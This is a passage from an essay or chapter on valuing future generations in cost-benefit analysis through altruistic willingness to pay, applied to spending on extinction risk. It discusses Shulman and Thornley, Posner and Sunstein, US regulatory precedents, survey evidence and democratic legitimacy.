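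They allow several exceptions. Regulators shouldn't count a preference that conflicts with the constitution or a statute, such as a wish for racial segregation. They also shouldn't count payments based on factual mistakes. Some people would pay for labels on genetically modified food because they wrongly think the food is unhealthy, and those people need information rather than a regulation. For AI, an agency could respect this exception by asking citizens what a given cut in extinction risk is worth to them and relying on experts to estimate the size of the cut.

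Another exception causes more trouble. Posner and Sunstein count what a person would pay to protect others only if that person would lose welfare when the others are harmed. They exclude someone who would pay to protect dolphins on principle but wouldn't suffer if the dolphins died. After human extinction, however, nobody would be left to suffer, so the only suffering from the loss of future generations would be worry beforehand and perhaps grief during the catastrophe. On this account, an agency should count what a citizen would pay to prevent extinction if she loses sleep over it, but not if she calmly judges that preventing it matters more than anything else.

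Shulman and Thornley point out that on some theories of welfare, people are worse off whenever the world fails to match their preferences, even if they never learn of it. Such a theory gives AWTP to prevent extinction a much firmer basis. But it also makes almost any opinion about the world a possible benefit or cost. Posner and Sunstein list people who would pay to ban contraceptives, alcohol or Sunday shopping, and accept that regulators need limits on which preferences to count.

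Some critics reject the whole approach. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in the 1980s that people who oppose the destruction of a forest are expressing a belief about what is right, which others should answer with reasons. Asking how much they would pay treats the belief as a taste. Posner and Sunstein accept part of this. If everyone like Sam disappeared, the amount people would pay to protect dolphins would fall to zero, but killing dolphins needlessly would still be wrong. Similarly, a society that stopped caring about its descendants would have an AWTP of zero, but this wouldn't show that its descendants' lives had no value.

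For Posner and Sunstein, AWTP measures one benefit among several, and the interests of the dolphins or future people count separately. Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend on future generations up to the amount citizens would pay, and no more. Posner and Sunstein's argument supports including AWTP in the calculation, but it doesn't show that AWTP should limit what a government does.

### Does altruism count twice?

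Economists' standard objection to including altruism is that it counts people's concern for others' benefits but not for others' costs. Suppose Anna and Ben could both have cleaner air if each paid $12. Each values their own cleaner air at $10 and would pay another $5 for the other to have it. The total benefit is $30 and the total cost is $24, so the project passes. But if Anna cares half as much about Ben's gains as about her own, she should care half as much about his costs too. Once the analyst includes those costs, the project fails, because each person loses $2 directly by paying $12 for a $10 benefit, and another $1 out of concern for the other's loss.

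The objection assumes that Anna cares about Ben's welfare as a whole. If she cares only about his health, not his bank balance, her $5 is an additional benefit, as the economist Michael Jones-Lee showed in the early 1990s. It is hard to tell from a survey answer which kind of concern a person has.

Shulman and Thornley reply that the objection doesn't apply to refuges and other measures that mainly benefit future people, who won't have to pay for them. If Ben hasn't been born and Anna pays for everything, Ben bears no cost to offset her concern for him.

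This is right if the government pays for the measure by taxing present consumption. But it might borrow and leave the debt to later taxpayers, or divert money from roads and research that future people would have inherited. Future people then bear part of the cost, and the analyst should subtract the value living people place on sparing them that cost from living people's AWTP. This correction will usually be small, since people who care about their descendants would rather have them inherit a debt than never exist.

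An analyst can also double-count by adding AWTP to a calculation that already includes a weight on future people. Posner and Sunstein would allow both, because the weight accounts for what happens to future people, while AWTP measures how living people feel about it. But an analyst who uses citizens' AWTP to set the weight can include only one of them.

### American precedents

US regulators have included altruism a few times, mostly when they had no other good way to measure a benefit. For its 2012 rule against prison rape, the Justice Department used a survey that asked people outside prison what they would pay to prevent a rape. Their answers implied a value of about $310,000 per adult victim. The department also looked at compensation in legal cases, which suggested about $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile. It concluded that the rule would be worth its cost if it prevented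 1,671 of about 209,400 cases of sexual abuse a year, which is under 1%.

The respondents had been asked about victims outside prison and might have offered less for prisoners, but the department refused to lower the figure on that ground. That may be the right moral decision, but it means officials corrected the public's preferences instead of just measuring them.

The same department used a break-even calculation for a 2010 rule on wheelchair access to buildings, including toilets. It valued the time that wheelchair users would save in toilets at $900 million, but couldn't put a price on avoiding humiliation. It therefore calculated how much other Americans would have to value the better access for each requirement to break even, which was between 2 and 7 cents per person per year. An agency could do the same for a refuge programme by asking whether Americans would plausibly pay a few dollars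 a year for it.

The courts have given this approach some support. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court rejected a formula for valuing damage to nature because it included what people would pay to use wild places but left out what they would pay for those places to exist.

These precedents are fairly weak support for counting concern about future people. Neither Justice Department rule dealt with people who might never exist, and Posner and Sunstein call such regulations unusual. Sunstein also ran the White House office that reviews regulations when the department issued both rules, so he is partly citing decisions he oversaw. In other cases, officials have mentioned moral concerns without pricing them. When the Department of Transportation required better rear visibility in cars, for example, it mentioned parents' wish not to run over their own children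 but put no money value on it. An agency like the EPA, which no longer puts a money value on deaths from fine particles, is unlikely to put one on concern for people in 2300.

### What people say about extinction

Shulman and Thornley suggest $5 a year per American, or $1.65 billion in total, for refuges. They assumed this figure rather than taking it from a survey, and chose it because it is small.

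Such an amount would pay for some measures but not others. The refuges for 10,000 people cost $14.3 billion more over ten years than they are worth to living Americans, so they need an AWTP of about $4.30 per person per year. The programme that pays a million researchers to leave a dangerous field needs about $1,400.

Survey evidence shows how people judge extinction, but not how much they would pay to prevent it. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Derek Parfit's claim that the loss of the last survivors is far worse than the deaths of most of humanity. In their 2019 study, only 23% of respondents initially judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

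Shulman and Thornley see this as a sign that longtermists could persuade many more people. The results also make it hard to say what citizens' preferences are. If the first group had simply not thought about the future, 50% seems a better guide than 23%. But the 77% figure depends on an optimistic assumption that respondents might not accept, and an official who told people the future would be miserable might get a much lower one.

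Even a reliable average wouldn't guarantee public support. Suppose that only people who consider extinction uniquely bad would pay to protect future generations.

| Share who would pay anything | Amount each would need to offer for an average of $5 | Vote on a $5 tax |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | $22 | Loses |
| 50% | $10 | Tied |
| 77% | $6.50 | Wins |

All three cases have the same AWTP, so a cost-benefit analysis would approve the refuges in each. In the first, however, 77% of citizens would vote against paying for them. This matters because Shulman and Thornley present their policy as democratically acceptable. A minority who care a great deal about the future might still get the refuges funded by supporting other groups' projects in return, as happens in most legislatures, but a policy can pass a test based on average willingness to pay and still lose a referendum.

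Other surveys find some concern for future people. Caviola and colleagues reported in 2022 that people tend to think creating happy people is good. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) report that a survey by Kevin Tobia and colleagues found that most legal professionals and laypeople think the law can and should protect future people much more than it does. In studies by Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues in the United States and China, people wanted much more spending on preventing extinction, but ranked it as one important issue among several. The median American put the risk of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be about 30% to become the top priority. Arguments did little to change these rankings, which is less encouraging for longtermists than the 2019 results.

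#### Answers that ignore the size of the benefit

Asking people directly for a dollar amount has its own problems. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued that respondents in such surveys are buying the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. Richard Carson, who defends the method, points to many other studies in which people offer more for larger benefits. However, the increases may still be far too small for the answers to be useful in a cost-benefit analysis.

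The problem is likely to be worse for extinction, because respondents must consider a tiny change in probability and a vast number of future lives. Suppose they would pay $5 a year for ten years whatever the programme achieves. The table shows the number of future people this payment implies, in units of today's population. It uses the same values as the refuge example, where each one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk adds $7.8 billion in benefits if NF is 1.

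| Cut in extinction risk | NF implied by $5 a year |
|---|---|
| 2 in 10 million | 10.6 |
| 2 in a million | 1.1 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

The same people seem close to the total view in the first row and almost indifferent to future generations in the last. An analyst who surveyed them about a small programme and applied the implied weight to a large one could overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of 100. It is safer to treat the $5 as a budget for protecting the future and look for the programmes that lower the risk most for that money. Citizens then still control how much they spend, but experts decide how to use the money.

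### Should governments go further than citizens want?

Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't adopt a strong longtermist policy. They expect most voters to turn against the taxes, spending cuts and restrictions it would bring, so they call it "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government couldn't adopt and maintain it.

They ask longtermists to try to raise citizens' altruistic willingness to pay by argument, but not to lobby for anything beyond it, even in private or after governments have funded everything that passes the cost-benefit test. One reason is respect for other citizens' preferences. Another is that people who suspect longtermists of wanting to impose heavy burdens may keep them out of politics altogether, and then nobody would campaign for measures that benefit both groups. The authors compare this to Parfit's example of a stranded hitchhiker.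 A driver will rescue him only if convinced that he will pay once they reach town, so the hitchhiker benefits from being someone who keeps such promises.

The analogy is limited because a driver deals with one person, while nobody can make promises for everyone who cares about the distant future. Voters also can't easily check what lobbyists ask for in private, so Shulman and Thornley suggest writing the test into executive orders and laws. Farmers and AI companies don't promise to seek only policies that pass a cost-benefit test, so longtermists who made that promise might lose influence.

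Toby Ord raised several objections to a draft of the chapter. He argued that many moral views besides standard longtermism treat extinction as especially bad. A conservative in the tradition of Edmund Burke might see humanity as a partnership across thousands of generations, and think it would be terrible for ours to end it. Such a person could want more protection than standard cost-benefit analysis recommends without demanding unlimited sacrifice. Longtermists too can accept limits on what a government may take from people. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on existential risks. That is hardly ruinous, though it is a larger share than Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost a little over 0.1% of US GDP a year.

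Thornley answered that a government can't use these other arguments to decide when to stop spending. An official who accepts that ending the chain of generations would be terrible still doesn't know how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending. An advantage of AWTP is that officials can in principle use it to set this threshold, though the bird study suggests that it might not give them a reliable answer in practice.

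Ord also thought that the phrase "democratically unacceptable" combines the claim that voters would reject a policy with the claim that adopting it would be wrong. He agreed that campaigners have to consider what is politically possible, but he saw nothing undemocratic about appealing to the interests of future people. Voters often admire leaders who persuade the public to accept a moral cause, as some did in the campaign against slavery. He also gave the example of a policy that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life on average. At $100 million per life, it fails any ordinary cost-benefit test, but few people would call it undemocratic.

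Thornley conceded the example. He said a policy becomes unacceptable only if its cost exceeds what citizens would pay by both a large factor and a large total amount. He also agreed that politicians may use longtermist arguments to win support for measures that pass the test. Little disagreement remains about small programmes or the kinds of argument people may use, but the two sides still disagree about whether officials may spend large sums before the public agrees.

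Posner and Sunstein argue that citizens have so many moral concerns competing for limited money that they may prefer to let elected representatives set the priorities. This helps Ord's case, because if they do, a parliament's decision to spend $10 a year per person on the distant future could reflect citizens' values better than a survey result of $5. But the argument depends on voters being able to remove representatives who get the priorities wrong, and voters would struggle to judge spending on a catastrophe that may never happen.

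### Trustees and representatives

The economist Arthur Pigou gave governments a much larger role. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he argued that people undervalue the future because their "telescopic faculty" is defective. He called the government a trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens, with a duty to protect natural resources from reckless use. On this view, the government can protect the interests of future people without the consent of present citizens who would rather use up those resources.

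Marglin considered this authoritarian. He took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of current members of the political community. On this view, future people count to the extent that present citizens care about them, and the isolation paradox shows that citizens might want to do more for them than one would infer from markets. Shulman and Thornley take essentially the same position.

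Sen was less sure that democracy could settle the question. He pointed out that if democracy requires everyone affected by a decision to take part in it, no decision about how much to save for the future can be democratic. Kenneth Arrow nevertheless appealed to democracy to defend discounting, arguing that most people's preferences favour the present.

Barrett and Schmidt describe how political philosophers have since dealt with this problem. On common theories, a government is legitimate if the people it rules consent, if it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens, or if it follows a fair democratic procedure. Large sacrifices for the distant future could fail all these tests. Measures against AI catastrophe that also protect living people should pass them more easily, because even citizens who don't care about the future have a reason to accept them.

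Some philosophers hold that a democracy should include everyone whom its decisions affect, or everyone whom it rules. Tyler John argues that whatever makes a government answerable to living people, such as its power to coerce them, also makes it answerable to future people. Ludvig Beckman replies that today's government doesn't rule future people, because they can repeal its laws. This is a good reply for tax codes and zoning rules, but it works badly for extinction, after which nobody would be left to repeal a law, and for an AI system that people can no longer switch off.

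The principle that everyone affected should have a say is hard to apply to extinction for a different reason. If the government's choice leads to extinction, the people who would otherwise have been born will never exist, so the choice won't have left any of them out. If possible people do count, they can't have one vote each, because their representatives would win every vote. Barrett and Schmidt cite a conservative estimate of about 10,000 future people for every person now alive. Practical proposals are much more modest, such as an official who speaks for future generations but can't overrule a parliament.

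Ross Mittiga argues that a climate emergency can make it legitimate for a government to use powers that would otherwise be illegitimate. Someone could say the same about existential risk. Barrett and Schmidt doubt that most theorists would accept this, and they warn that a permanent state of emergency would threaten the future by making it easier for a dictatorship to entrench itself. They also report that authoritarian governments have a poor environmental record, and that democracies generally did better in the one attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals. A longtermist therefore has practical reasons to prefer democracy, even if voters reject some measures a longtermist would choose.

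### Which side does consumer sovereignty support?

Living citizens usually know more than officials about their own lives, but not about life in 2200, so their knowledge is no reason to let them decide what future lives are worth. However, their objection to officials spending their money according to officials' own tastes applies fully to a tax to benefit future people, and it supports Marglin's position and that of Shulman and Thornley.

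But AI development can also harm future people, and the objection to official spending is weaker in that case. When a factory pollutes a river, analysts value clean water at what the people downstream would pay for it, regardless of how much the factory's owners care about them. Suppose a reckless AI project left humanity alive but permanently under the control of systems it didn't choose. If we set aside the non-identity problem, consumer sovereignty would require us to value that harm at what the people living under those systems would pay to be free of them. Using the AWTP of the generation that built the systems would be like valuing clean water by how much the factory's owners care about the people downstream. In this case, a trustee who estimated future people's preferences would follow consumer sovereignty more closely than a government that reflected only its present citizens' preferences.

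Extinction is different because people who never exist have no preferences to estimate. A trustee can reasonably assume that people in 2200 would value staying alive about as much as we do. This assumption helps set the value of a future life, but it doesn't establish how much weight to give to whether those people exist at all. Consumer sovereignty can't determine that weight, so it can't show that Pigou was wrong to look for it elsewhere.

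Borrowing could reduce the conflict by letting beneficiaries pay. John Broome has suggested something similar for climate policy, where present people would protect the climate but leave their descendants less of other kinds of wealth. The refuges would cost each American $50 over ten years. If the government borrowed this for fifty years at a real interest rate of 2%, later taxpayers would owe about $135 for each American alive today, and their incomes would probably be at least twice as high. Present citizens would give up very little, so even a low AWTP might be enough. But the people who repaid the loan would have had no vote on it, and in most possible futures they would be paying for refuges that nobody had needed.
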